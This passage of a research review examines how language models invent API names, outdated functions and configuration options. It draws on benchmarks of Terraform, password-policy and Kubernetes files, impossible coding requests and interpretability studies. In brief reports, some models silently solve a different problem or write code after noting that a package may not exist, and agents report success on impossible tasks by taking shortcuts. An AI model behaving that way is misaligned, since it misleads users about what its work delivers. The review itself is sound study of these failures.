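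The Huawei result also reflects missing context. An engineer who had only the snippet and had never seen the project would have to guess too. Adding other project files to the prompt reduced the errors, but only some of the files fit. When the researchers supplied a list of valid functions, the models still hallucinated 44% of the project-specific calls on average. These were small models from 2023, and the preliminary study has no results for newer ones. Current coding agents can open a project's files themselves, which should help when they open the right ones.

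### Recent changes as a form of rarity

When a library's developers rename a function, public code may have thousands of examples of the old name but at first has none of the new one. The training data for a model trained soon afterwards will contain far more examples of the old name, and the new name will be rare even if the library is very popular.

In *How and Why LLMs Use Deprecated APIs in Code Completion?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested seven models, including GPT-3.5, on 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements from eight Python libraries. They found 28,125 pieces of public code that used one or the other, cut each piece off just before the line containing the function, and asked the models to write the next line. Most answers used neither function. Among those that used one, 25% to 38% used the deprecated one.

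The models mostly followed the code they were given. When the original programmer had used the deprecated function, 70% to 90% of these answers did too, compared with 9% to 18% when the programmer had used the replacement. The overall rate of deprecated calls therefore depends on the mix of prompts. This test had about twice as many prompts from code that used the replacement as from code that used the deprecated function. With equal numbers of each, GPT-3.5's rate would have been about 49% instead of 37%. Some of the deprecated calls may also have been right for the project, if it used an older version of the library.

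Frequency does not explain all the differences between libraries. In the code that Wang and colleagues collected for SciPy, replacements were about six times as common as deprecated functions, but the models used the deprecated ones in roughly 30% to 50% of the relevant answers. For NumPy, where replacements were about five times as common, the rate was around 20% or lower. The researchers suggest that models have more trouble when a function moves without otherwise changing. For example, the machine learning library PyTorch moved `torch.lstsq` to `torch.linalg.lstsq`, and the two versions appear in very similar code.

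Those models are now old, but newer ones have a similar problem. LibEvoBench, which Cipollone and colleagues published in June 2026, covers 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. It compares stable functions, which stayed the same in every version, with evolving functions, which developers added, changed or withdrew. The 13 models tested did about equally well on stable functions in every version, but their scores on evolving functions fell as the versions became more recent. With GPT-5.1 and PyTorch, the gap between the two groups grew from 7.5 points in the oldest version to 24.8 in the newest. When the model was allowed to reason before answering, the gap in the newest version was still 21.7 points.

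Cipollone and colleagues used the developers' published cutoff dates to check whether scores declined because the newest versions came out after the models' training data ended. GPT-5.5's scores on evolving functions declined even though its training data runs to December 2025, later than every version in the benchmark. Among models whose cutoff fell within the period covered, scores on these functions fell by 4.8 points across versions released before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it.

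The researchers attribute the decline to how much code used each version by the time of training. This explanation fits the idea that recent details are a kind of rare detail, but the researchers did not count the code for each version in any model's training data. Naming the required version in the prompt made almost no difference. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never used the web search tool available to it on 16,444 PyTorch tasks, all of which stated the version.

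Models also tend to choose older versions of libraries. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 programming tasks based on Stack Overflow questions. The models mostly chose a few popular versions, which lagged 9 to 31 months behind the models' knowledge cutoffs.

Benchmarks that run the code are stricter than those that compare names. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes to Python libraries from after December 2023, which most of the 11 models they tested could not have seen. Given a short description of a change, the models used the new or updated function in 75% of their answers, and 43% of those answers ran. Full documentation raised the share that ran to 66%. All the models were fairly old or small. The paper also cites GitChameleon 2.0, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models succeeded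 in 48% to 51% of tasks that required a particular library version.

A program can fail to run even when the model invented nothing. Ashik and colleagues traced 27% of the execution failures to incorrect parameters and 16% to behavior that the function didn't have. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) introduces another test of this kind, VersionExec, which runs each program under an old and a new version of a library. It leaves out programs that work under both, so it is useful for studying version problems but not for estimating how common they are.

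### Results for newer models

No published benchmark appears to report invented API calls by how common the API is for models released in 2025 or 2026. CloudAPIBench's figures for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, are therefore still the best direct evidence, but they probably overstate current models' error rates.

*Automating API Documentation from Crowdsourced Knowledge* (2026) does compare APIs by popularity, but it also used GPT-4o and tested documentation instead of code. Its system, AutoDoc, finds discussions of an API on Stack Overflow and has the model summarize them. AutoDoc was less accurate for less popular APIs. These APIs had fewer discussions to draw on, so the model had to rely more on what it had learned in training. Its training data probably contained less about them too, and the study does not separate the two effects.

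LibEvoBench shows how much the rate of invention varies among newer models, though it has no frequency bands. Models had to identify evolving functions from a description, and the table gives the share of answers that named a function found in none of the versions covered.

| Model | PyTorch | NumPy | SciPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34.2% | 9.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.7% | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.1% | 8.1% | 19.5% |
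| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.7% | 1.3% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 33.8% | 7.4% | 17.0% |

GPT-5.5 invented names about a fifth as often as GPT-5.1 did, so the problem has shrunk quickly in at least one family of models. But all five models invented the most names for PyTorch, even though the researchers found about 1.4 million uses of PyTorch on GitHub, compared with 24,000 of SciPy. A popular library can still have many obscure functions, and the test covers these as well as the well-known ones, so a library's popularity is a poor substitute for counts of its individual functions.

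## Error analyses of generated configuration files

A configuration file consists almost entirely of names and values that another program defines, so writing one depends heavily on remembering them. The studies of generated configuration files below show what kinds of mistakes models make and what happens when a program reads a file that contains an invented name. They don't record how common each property is in public code, so they can't confirm that models do worse on rare properties.

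### Errors in Terraform files

Terraform creates cloud infrastructure, such as servers and databases, from a written description. The description lists resources, each of a named type. A resource can contain arguments, which are single settings, and blocks, which are groups of related settings. Each cloud company has a plug-in, called a provider, that supplies the schema for its resources.

Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025), in *IaC Generation with LLMs*, had GPT-4o write Terraform files for 458 AWS tasks from the IaC-Eval benchmark. They had to repair the benchmark first, because only 59% of its reference solutions passed Terraform's planning step. Some of the reference solutions had syntax errors or used deprecated settings.

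GPT-4o did worse than the unrepaired reference solutions. Terraform rejected 288 of its files, or 62.9%. Another 46 were valid but did not do what the task asked, and 124 were valid and suitable. The rejected files produced 774 error messages, with a median of two per file and a maximum of 17. One researcher sorted the messages by hand and two others reviewed the results. The table shows the most common errors and how many of the unsupported names had no recorded deprecation.

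| Error | Count | No deprecation found |
|---|---|---|
| Argument that the schema does not allow | 326 | 309 |
| Required argument missing | 140 | |
| Block that the schema does not allow | 104 | 102 |
| Required block missing | 64 | |
| Resource type that does not exist | 44 | 44 |
| All other errors | 96 | |

Only 12 of the 774 errors were Terraform syntax errors. GPT-4o could write valid syntax but often did not use the names the provider accepts.

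A few of the valid files contained a different kind of mistake. One task asked for a serverless cluster on MSK, Amazon's service for streaming data. The right resource type was `aws_msk_serverless_cluster`, but GPT-4o used `aws_msk_cluster`, which is also real. Nekrasov and colleagues suggest that the model defaulted to the more common of two similar types. That would fit the pattern in CloudAPIBench, but they did not count how often either type occurs in public code.

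### Poor recall or outdated knowledge

A name that Terraform rejects could be invented, or it could be outdated, accepted by an earlier version of the provider. To tell these apart, Nekrasov and colleagues searched the provider's changelog, the developers' record of changes in each version, from June 2017 to April 2025. They found 19 of the 474 unsupported arguments, blocks and resource types listed as deprecated, and classified the other 455 as hallucinated.

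They concluded that GPT-4o's knowledge of what had been removed was fairly accurate, and that its main problem was recalling the schemas. If the main problem had been outdated knowledge, more of the rejected names would probably have been valid once. The omissions fit this conclusion too, since only two of the missing arguments and blocks matched a change in the schema.

The researchers think the training data is a likely cause. Public Terraform code often wraps resources in modules, which are reusable packages with their own argument names. A module might accept `enable_backup` and translate it into several resource settings. A model trained on many such modules could write `enable_backup` directly in a resource, where it isn't a valid argument.

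However, this explanation is at least as consistent with missing knowledge as with poor recall. A model that learned from modules and partial examples may never have learned the full schema. The changelog can't show which problem the model had. That would take a test like the one by Calderon and colleagues, who checked whether a model had stored a fact before asking it to retrieve it. Supplying the schema roughly doubled the share of GPT-4o's files that Terraform accepted, but it would help whether the model had never learned the schema or had failed to recall it.

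The comparison was also unlikely to find stale details. Developers of Terraform providers first deprecate an argument, which then still works but triggers a warning, and remove it only in a later major release. The AWS provider's last major release before GPT-4o's training data ended came five months earlier, in May 2023. Anything deprecated but not yet removed caused no error, so it could not appear among the 774. But in the files that Terraform accepted, outdated resources accounted for 10 of the 42 errors that the researchers categorized.

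The changelog search can also misclassify real arguments as inventions. The published rule looks for entries that mention both the resource and the rejected name. If an entry contains the word "deprecated", the name counts as deprecated. Otherwise it counts as never documented. The rule would therefore count an argument as invented if the developers recorded its removal without using that word, or if the argument is current but the model put it in the wrong place.

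### A real argument in the wrong place

The paper's example of an invalid argument seems to be a case of this. GPT-4o used `set_identifier` in an `aws_route53_record`, a resource that connects a domain name to a server. According to the error message, an argument of that name "is not expected here".

But `set_identifier` is a real argument of that resource. It distinguishes records that share a domain name, for example when a company sends 90% of its visitors to one server and 10% to another. A copy of the provider's documentation, *Resource: awsRoute53Record*, lists it as optional in general and required for weighted records like these. The documentation published by Pulumi (2026), a company with a similar tool, still includes it. The correct arrangement, in shortened form, looks like this:

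```
resource "aws_route53_record" "shop" {
  name = "shop"
  type = "A"

  weighted_routing_policy {
    weight = 90
  }

  set_identifier = "main"
}
```

The `weighted_routing_policy` block accepts only `weight`, and `set_identifier` goes outside it. Terraform accepts this arrangement. In *Not able to create the route53 weighted record same as aws console*, a question on the forum of Terraform's developer, HashiCorp, a user posted a record written this way and the output from creating it. The user complained about how the record grouped two addresses.

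GPT-4o named its resource `weighted_record`, so it probably put `set_identifier` inside the block, next to `weight`. The error message shows only the rejected line, so another cause is possible. Either way, `set_identifier` is a real argument. By the perfect-debugger test of Dasu and colleagues, the mistake looks like an ordinary error, because a debugger would only have to move the line.

One example doesn't show how many of the 309 arguments were real names in the wrong place. The figure for resource types is more reliable, because a resource type always appears at the top level and can't end up in the wrong block. For arguments and blocks, looking up each rejected name in the provider's full schema would settle the question. Nekrasov and colleagues extracted those schemas for another part of the study, but the published classification relies on the changelog.

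If many of the 309 were misplaced, the number of inventions would fall, but the case against outdated knowledge as the cause would still hold. A model that writes `set_identifier` in a weighted record has learned that the argument exists and when to use it, but not the structure around it.

### Newer models

*Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, May 2026) tested seven models on AWS tasks. It used Terraform's `validate` command, which checks a file against the provider's schema without creating any resources. The command accepted 85.3% of the files from GPT-5.4, 80.4% from Claude Opus 4.5 and 78.6% from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

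These rates are far above GPT-4o's 37.1%, but much of the gap may come from differences between the tests. Vargas and colleagues used only 17 of the 458 IaC-Eval tasks, all involving storage, encryption keys or networks, and half of the prompts included a sample configuration. On this test, the open model WizardCoder-33B scored 77.8%, almost the same as Gemini. IaC-Eval had reported a score of 9% for WizardCoder-33B on the full benchmark in 2024, although that test also required the files to do what the task asked.

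Models failed for different reasons. GPT-5.4 and Claude mostly failed by referring to resources that they had not declared anywhere in the file. These mistakes are inconsistencies within the file, so they are weak evidence of what the models know about the provider. Gemini, WizardCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B more often used what the researchers describe as outdated AWS syntax, which casts some doubt on the conclusion that staleness is a minor problem. The paper gives no counts for these categories.

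One example that Vargas and colleagues give of outdated syntax may be another misplaced name. Some models put a `versioning_configuration` block inside the storage bucket resource, which Vargas and colleagues attribute to a form that version 4 of the provider removed. But the old block was called `versioning`, and `versioning_configuration` belongs to a newer, separate resource, so these models seem to have combined the old location with the new name.

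Results for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines, look better. Kubernetes reads its settings from files called manifests. *IaC-Guard-V* (2026) gave models 20 manifests with security problems to repair. Two Claude models, Sonnet and Opus, repaired all of them with every method tested, while Meta's Maverick repaired 45% with only a plain prompt. With only 20 manifests, a perfect score is still compatible with a true success rate of about 85%. Repair is also easier than writing from scratch in one respect, because the existing manifest contains many of the right names.

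*IaC-Guard-V* attributes the gap between Kubernetes manifests and Terraform partly to their schemas. Kubernetes schemas are fairly flat and well documented, whereas Terraform covers hundreds of resource types with rules specific to each provider. Terraform resources also depend on one another more often.

Even a very small model can learn the common parts of Kubernetes. In *Context-Instrumental Data Distillation for Kubernetes Manifest Generation*, Kozachok, Bakaev and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder on 1,200 manifests that had passed automatic checks. The trained model passed 183 of 200 test tasks under checks that rejected unknown fields. The test tasks came from the same artificial source as the training examples, so real requests would probably be harder. Most of the failures were schema errors, such as placing `volumeMounts`, a real field, in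 the wrong part of the manifest.

### Programs that ignore invented names

Terraform stops when it finds an unknown argument. Many other programs carry on without an error or warning, which is silent acceptance.

In *How Good LLM-Generated Password Policies Are?*, Vaidya, Patwardhan and Kundu (2025) asked seven models to turn plain-English password policies into `pwquality.conf` files, with five attempts per policy. On Linux, this file sets the rules for new passwords, such as a minimum length (`minlen`) and the number of characters that must differ from the old password (`difok`).

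GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini each averaged less than one invented parameter per file, and a model from Cohere averaged the most. Bloom, an older open model, invented nothing because it returned only blank files. It also scored well on accuracy, since a blank file leaves every setting at its default and some of the policies required the defaults. Giving the models a link to the official documentation had mixed effects.

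One policy prompt described only the default settings. Another was long and consisted mostly of rules that `pwquality.conf` cannot enforce. On average, the models invented more parameters for the long prompt. The increase was largest in Llama 3, while Gemini and o3-mini invented slightly fewer.

When the researchers installed the files, Linux ignored invented parameters such as `check_userpass` and enforced the valid ones. Vaidya and colleagues therefore treat a file with a few invented parameters as equivalent to the same file without them. The computer behaves the same way in both cases, but the administrator may be worse off with the invented parameters, because someone who asks for a rule and sees a line that appears to set it has reason to think the rule is in force.

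A real parameter with an invalid value had worse effects. If `minlen` was set to a word instead of a number, the first attempt to change a password failed with an error. On the next attempt, Linux fell back on its default rules and ignored the entire file, including its correct settings. Cohere's model caused a similar failure by leaving out equals signs. For one policy, three of the model's five files would have enforced nothing.

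A case from the programming language SWI-Prolog shows how an ignored option can remove a safeguard. The forum post *LLM generated code with hallucinated predicate options* describes code that a language model wrote to open a database. The code passed the option `access(readonly)` to `db_attach`, a real library operation. The option does not exist, but the code ran without an error because many SWI-Prolog operations ignore options they don't recognize. Anyone reading the code would have thought the program could not change the data.

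The user was trying to test every line of the program and found the problem while investigating failed tests, which the model had also written. According to the post, the mistake would probably have gone unnoticed for longer without this testing. The post is a single report and doesn't name the model.

### Whether invented names are the least harmful errors

Some programmers consider invented names a minor problem. Simon Willison (2025) argues in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* that running the code immediately exposes a nonexistent method. The programmer can then fix it or give the error message to the model, and coding agents that run their own code often do this automatically. A false statement in prose produces no error message, so the reader has to check the facts. Willison considers mistakes that produce no error the real danger in code.

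The Terraform results mostly support him. Terraform rejected all 474 unsupported names during validation. The outdated resources that passed validation and the wrong type of MSK cluster were harder to notice.

However, the argument depends on the faulty line running. In Python, a call to a nonexistent method in a rarely used branch causes no error until the program reaches that branch. Willison recognizes this risk and writes that he has often regretted assuming that such code worked. He advises testing the code by hand, because neither a clean run nor automated tests prove that it does the right thing.

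Silent acceptance is a stronger counterexample to Willison's claim, because the faulty line can run many times without any sign of trouble. His examples are methods and libraries, and the claim holds up much better for an invented function than for an invented option or configuration property. By his own standard, `access(readonly)` is a dangerous mistake because it produced no error, though the way the user found it supports his advice about testing. Strict validation settings can turn an ignored name into an error if the program has them.

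Chris Krycho objected on different grounds a week later, in *Yes, Hallucinations are the "Least Dangerous"—Exactly*. He accepts that obvious inventions are the least dangerous mistakes, but thinks programmers are right to lose confidence when they see one. Whether a method exists is one of the easiest things to check about a program, and he argues that a model that gets this wrong will also get subtler things wrong.

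The Terraform study can't test this directly. Terraform had to accept a file before the researchers could judge whether it suited its task, so they have no figures on subtler mistakes in the files with invented names.

### How small error rates compound

A model can be right about nearly every property and still produce many faulty files. Suppose a file sets ten properties and the model gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole file is correct is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. At 90% per property, it is about 35%. The chance is much lower for longer files, as the table shows.

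| Accuracy per property | 10 properties | 30 properties | 100 properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 4% | less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

Errors cluster in some files rather than occurring independently. GPT-4o made 774 errors in 458 Terraform files, or about 1.7 per file. If these had been distributed at random, about 18% of the files would have had no errors, but 37% had none. Some of this clustering probably reflects length and difficulty, since a long file about an unfamiliar service gives the model more chances to make mistakes.

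*SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Amazon Web Services, shows a similar pattern. It tested 20 models from 2024 and 2025 on 100 changes to projects that use the AWS Cloud Development Kit, which lets programmers describe infrastructure in ordinary languages such as Python. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 53% of the individual tests but completed only 34% of the tasks, because a task counted only if all its tests passed. If each task had two independent tests, a 53% pass rate would have meant completing 28% of the tasks, and with more tests the figure would have been lower. A test in this benchmark can fail even if the model hasn't invented a name.

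When errors cluster, more files are entirely correct than the simple calculation predicts, but the faulty ones contain more mistakes each. This somewhat supports Krycho's view that a visible error is a reason to distrust the rest of the file. With Terraform, the first rejected name prompts someone to check the file. An ignored parameter in a `pwquality.conf` file doesn't, so any other mistakes in that file are likely to remain as well.

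## Tests that ask for things that do not exist

When Terraform rejects a name that a model wrote, it can be hard to tell whether the model made the name up or put a real one in the wrong place. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking for something that doesn't exist, because any code that claims to provide it must be an invention. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) similarly explains that impossible tasks are useful because an agent that reports success on one must have taken a shortcut. These tests also show what models do with names they have never seen.

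### 270 impossible requests

For *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu and colleagues wrote 270 requests that nobody could satisfy, in six programming languages. Theoretical impossibilities make up 118 of them, such as an exact count of the different items in a data stream using a fixed amount of memory. Most of the others name a plausible package, module, compiler option or language feature that doesn't exist, such as the Rust package `serde_ultra`. The rest include misspelled names, packages from the wrong language and altered versions of classic problems.

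Each request comes with a note on why it is impossible. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the request, the note and the response, and labeled the response a hallucination, a refusal or correct. A correct response solves the problem without refusing, for example by fixing a misspelled name. A response that warned that a package didn't exist but included code for it anyway counted as a hallucination. One of the researchers also labeled a sample of 138 responses, and the judge caught 42 of the 45 hallucinations in it. The researcher reviewed the disagreements after seeing the judge's labels, so the two sets were not fully independent.

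A model could score well on this test by refusing everything. To detect this, Dasu and colleagues added 91 controls, which are impossible requests with a small change that makes them possible. In one control, a real package replaces the nonexistent one.

They tested 17 models with downloadable weights and 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters. On average, the models hallucinated on 54% of the impossible requests, refused 31% and answered the other 15% correctly. The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 controls, so they were far more likely to hallucinate on an impossible request than to refuse a valid one. Hallucination rates ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B.

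### Larger models and plausible names

Larger models were much better at recognizing theoretical impossibilities but only somewhat better at recognizing false names. The table shows hallucination rates by model size. The last column covers only packages for Rust and npm, the main JavaScript registry.

| Parameters | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible nonexistent things | npm and Rust packages |
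|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion (4 models) | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion (8 models) | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more (5 models) | 32% | 61% | 85% |

MiniMax-M3 accounts for most of the difference between the middle and top groups on plausible names. It hallucinated on 31% of these requests, while the other four large models averaged just under 70%, about the same as the middle group. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, hallucinated on all 22 requests for npm and Rust packages.

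MiniMax-M3 reasons at great length, which may explain its better results. But this also caused it to reach the output limit before answering on 28 of the 361 tasks, including eight controls. When the researchers raised the limit eightfold, it finished 23 of the 28.

The groups differ in more than size. The smallest models are also the oldest, and the models in the lower two groups ran in a compressed form that can reduce accuracy. The best comparison is between two of OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B, which share a training recipe. Both hallucinated on 46% of the impossible requests. On plausible names, the smaller model's rate was 79% and the larger one's was 80%. On theoretical impossibilities, the larger model did slightly better, at 26% compared with 30%, a difference of only about five requests. Only the smaller model was compressed, which should have put it at a disadvantage,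 if anything.

A likely reason for the split is that textbooks and lectures repeatedly explain the famous impossibility results, whereas almost nobody writes that a particular package does not exist. A model can only infer this from never having seen the name. But a model that refused every unfamiliar name would also refuse real packages it hadn't seen because they are very rare or came out after its training data ended. We can't learn much from the controls about how well models can tell the difference, because Dasu and colleagues don't break them down by how common the real packages are.

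### From one false name to false options

In one request, a developer on a deadline needs the npm package `dotenv-vault-lite` to load environment variables (settings a program reads from outside its own code). The package does not exist, but 16 of the 17 models wrote code for it.

DeepSeek-V3.2 began with a command to install the package. Its first example loaded the package and called a function named `config`. A second, more advanced example gave that function three options:

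```
dotenv.config({
  path: '.env.production',
  encoding: 'utf8',
  debug: true
});
```

The response also gave a version for TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and a security tip about keeping the settings file out of shared code. The tip is sound, which makes the rest look more trustworthy. But the package doesn't exist, so everything specific to it, including the `config` function and the options, is false.

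The model probably took the invented options from `dotenv`, a popular real package whose `config` function accepts `path`, `encoding` and `debug`. The variable in DeepSeek's example is also called `dotenv`. Once the model had treated the made-up name as real, a typical page of documentation was the most natural way to continue.

Other responses also contained false background. When asked about `-Zsecure-runtime`, a nonexistent Rust compiler option, gpt-oss 120B described it as still experimental and provided a troubleshooting table. MiniMax-M3 attributed the fictional package `@secure-io/sanitize` to Microsoft, which would give a reader less reason to check whether it exists. The request was for code to remove dangerous content from web pages, so a malicious package with that name could do serious damage.

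The models gave no warning in 66% of hallucinations. In 19%, the model said that the thing might not exist or the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. In 13%, it solved a different problem without saying so. The two oldest models gave warnings in only 4% of their hallucinations, compared with 29% for the three models that hallucinated least. Some of the remaining failures therefore aren't simply due to a lack of knowledge, since the answer contains the right objection. These shares are rough because the judge and the human labels agreed on the type of hallucination in only 67% of the cases checked.

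Simon Willison argues that running the code exposes invented names. This would apply to most of the hallucinations about plausible names, since in 77% of them the code tried to install, import or call something nonexistent. In another 18%, the model wrote ordinary code with real functions and put the fictional name in a comment or explanation. That code could run without an error, and the user might believe it used the feature they had asked for.

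### Misspellings, wording and false premises

Models did much better when a name was a misspelling of a real one. They hallucinated on 14% of misspelled package names, compared with 94% of fictional npm packages, though npm had the highest rate of any category. The rates for other fictional packages were 87% for Rust, 63% for both Python and Go, and 33% for Java. The scoring also favors misspellings because a model passes if it uses the real package, so one that wrote a very common name out of habit would pass without detecting the mistake.

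Twist, Harman and colleagues studied requests modeled on developers' queries in *Library hallucinations in LLM-generated code* (2025). According to Dasu and colleagues' summary, misspelled names and requests with future dates both led models to import libraries that don't exist. The effect of future dates fits the evidence that models perform poorly with recent library versions, about which they have seen little code.

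People also accept plausible false assumptions more readily than implausible ones. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) gives the example of someone who mentions taking their dog, or their penguin, to the vet. A listener who doesn't know what pets the speaker has will accept the dog more easily. Fictional package names such as `express-fastrouter` are plausible in the same way, because many real packages have similar names.

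The wording of a request mattered too. Dasu and colleagues put each request into one of ten templates. Models hallucinated on 64% of requests for an internal documentation example and 63% of those about modernizing a service, compared with 44% of those that began as a quick question and 43% of those from someone learning the language. Requests that mentioned a deadline or a tech lead fell in between, so pressure seems to matter less than whether the request sounds like settled, routine work. The gap between the documentation template and the two question templates was 21 points, with a margin of error of about 13 points. Each request appeared in only one template, so some of the gap may come from the requests themselves.

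Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, avoided this weakness by asking different questions about the same invented terms. These were scientific, medical and legal terms and names of events and creative works, rather than code, and none appear in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. When asked directly whether a term existed, Gemini 3.6 Flash failed to object to 6% of the invented terms. When asked what the term meant, which assumes that it exists, the model failed to object to 42%. Size didn't reliably help here either. On the question about meaning, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters failed on 51% of the terms and one with 8 billion on 26%.

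Telling a model to check for errors can make it much more likely to point out a faulty problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation*, deleted information from programming problems or inserted misleading comments and hints. GPT-4.1 pointed out the fault in 23% of these problems without being asked and in 81% when the prompt told it to check for errors. For o4-mini, the figures were 12% and 71%. But the score counts only faulty problems, so a model that complained about every problem would get 100%. The problems also contained no made-up packages or functions.

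In the tests by Dasu and colleagues, the choice of request explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15% for the choice of model. On ten of the twelve requests for fictional npm packages, at least 16 of the 17 models hallucinated. Dasu and colleagues suggest that programming tools ask the model whether a request is feasible before asking for the code. The other two studies give some reason to expect this to help, though neither tested it on package names.

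### Closed models

Dasu and colleagues tested no closed models, the best of which may do better. In *I benchmarked 10 LLMs on slopsquatting*, Rubino tested 30 nonexistent package names on models including GPT-5.4 and several from the Claude 4 series. Failure rates ranged from 0% to 87%, and a small coding model run on a local computer had the highest. The results are not independent, because Rubino first published them on the website of DepScope, a package-checking tool that the same test evaluates. With only 30 names, even an observed failure rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of about 10%.

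Arena, which publishes comparisons of AI models, ran a larger test called BullshitBench, with 100 nonsensical questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of them, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each rejected 48%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected 13%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three judges, which may have helped its score. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help, and in several model families it made the results worse.

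Arena's results suggest that training can greatly improve how models respond to false premises. They are weaker evidence about invented names, because the questions combine real terms in ways that make no sense. A model can work out that such a question is incoherent from what it knows about the terms, much as it can with a theoretical impossibility. In the tests by Dasu and colleagues, larger models improved most on requests of that kind.

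The consumer versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude also search the web before answering, and Jung and Gonen noticed that searching often helped the models recognize invented terms. Tests without search may therefore overstate the problem for people who use those products.

### Accepting a name and inventing one

In most of these tests, the user supplies the false name, so the results measure how readily models accept it but not how often they invent names unprompted. The two rates can be very different. DeepSeek-V3.2 hallucinated on 53% of the impossible requests and gpt-oss 20B on 46%, but neither hallucinated on any of the 91 controls. In a test of earlier models described in IT Brew's *why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025), 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named and 21.7% of those that open models named did not exist.

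The two tendencies seem related, since models that hallucinated more on the impossible requests usually hallucinated more on the controls too, with a correlation of 0.64. Even MiniMax-M3 invented Java methods for a control, calling `shutdownNow` on a type of queue that has no such method. Other Java objects have a method with that name, so this looks like another transplanted detail.

Some requests make a doubtful assumption without naming anything that doesn't exist. One of the coding questions in *HalluHard* asks for five Scala libraries that keep clusters of computers in sync by a particular method, which assumes at least five exist. Without web search, 26% of Claude Opus 4.5's responses to the benchmark's coding questions contained an invented package, function or argument, compared with 32% for both Gemini 3 Pro and the reasoning version of GPT-5.2. Invented function calls were more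 common than invented packages.

### Nonexistent things and rare things

Jung and Gonen propose using nonexistent terms to predict how models will handle rare ones, which are harder to collect and check. They compared how often eight models declined to answer questions about nonexistent, rare and common terms. Across combinations of model, question type and dataset, the rate for nonexistent terms had a correlation of 0.78 with the rate for rare terms and 0.31 with the rate for common terms.

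*HalluHard*, however, found that models declined to answer short questions about made-up artworks and research papers more often than short questions about real but obscure ones. The paper suggests that obscure items leave enough traces in the training data to encourage a guess, but not enough to get the answer right.

The two findings are compatible, because two rates can rise and fall together even if one is always higher. Neither study tested this with APIs. If the pattern in *HalluHard* holds for APIs, models may be more likely to invent options for an obscure real library than for a fictional one. Checking the registry wouldn't reveal the invented options, because the library exists.

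## Evidence from inside the model

Language models usually present invented options as confidently as real ones, but their internal activity may differ between the two. Researchers have found signals inside language models that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones. The probabilities that models assign to API names also give some warning of mistakes. However, a model can still answer without expressing doubt when these signals are present.

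### Known and unknown names

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents each token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Individual numbers in the list are hard to interpret because each helps to represent many things at once. A sparse autoencoder is a separate neural network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few features, chosen from thousands. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognize. Researchers can strengthen a feature by adding its pattern of numbers to the hidden state, then observe how the model's answer changes.

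Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method to look for signs that a model recognizes a name. They tested Google's Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they left out the rest.

Some features separated the two groups in all four categories. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The researchers then asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 model about unknown items. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model refused almost every question. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts. For example, the model first declined to answer a question about Wilson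 Brown, a nonexistent basketball player, but made up an answer when they strengthened the feature.

These changes were about twice the size of the hidden state, so they don't show how much the features matter in normal use. In a second experiment, which is more informative on that point, the researchers altered the model so that it could no longer produce the "unknown" feature, and refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

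The features came from the base model, which had no training in refusing questions. Chat training therefore seems to have connected refusals to a distinction the model had already learned. The "unknown" feature also reduced the attention from later parts of the model to the name, even for known names. This might be one reason models sometimes fail to recall facts they have stored.

### Refusing by default

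Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A "can't answer" response is active by default for any question. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates features for known subjects, which suppress that response, and the model answers. The name "Michael Batkin" doesn't activate those features, so the model declines. When the researchers activated the known-subject features artificially, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

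The mechanism can fail when a model recognizes a name but knows little else about it. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper that he didn't write. It said it couldn't answer with confidence when asked the same question about a less well-known researcher.

Something similar could happen with code. A model that recognizes PyTorch might readily answer questions about an obscure PyTorch function. This would fit the finding by Cipollone and colleagues that models invented more names for PyTorch than for less popular libraries. But these experiments concerned people and facts about them, not functions or options. Anthropic also cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

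On this account, models should decline requests for packages they have never seen, because unfamiliar names leave the default refusal in place. The open models that Dasu and colleagues tested usually wrote the code anyway, but more recent studies suggest that many open models don't refuse by default.

### Answering by default

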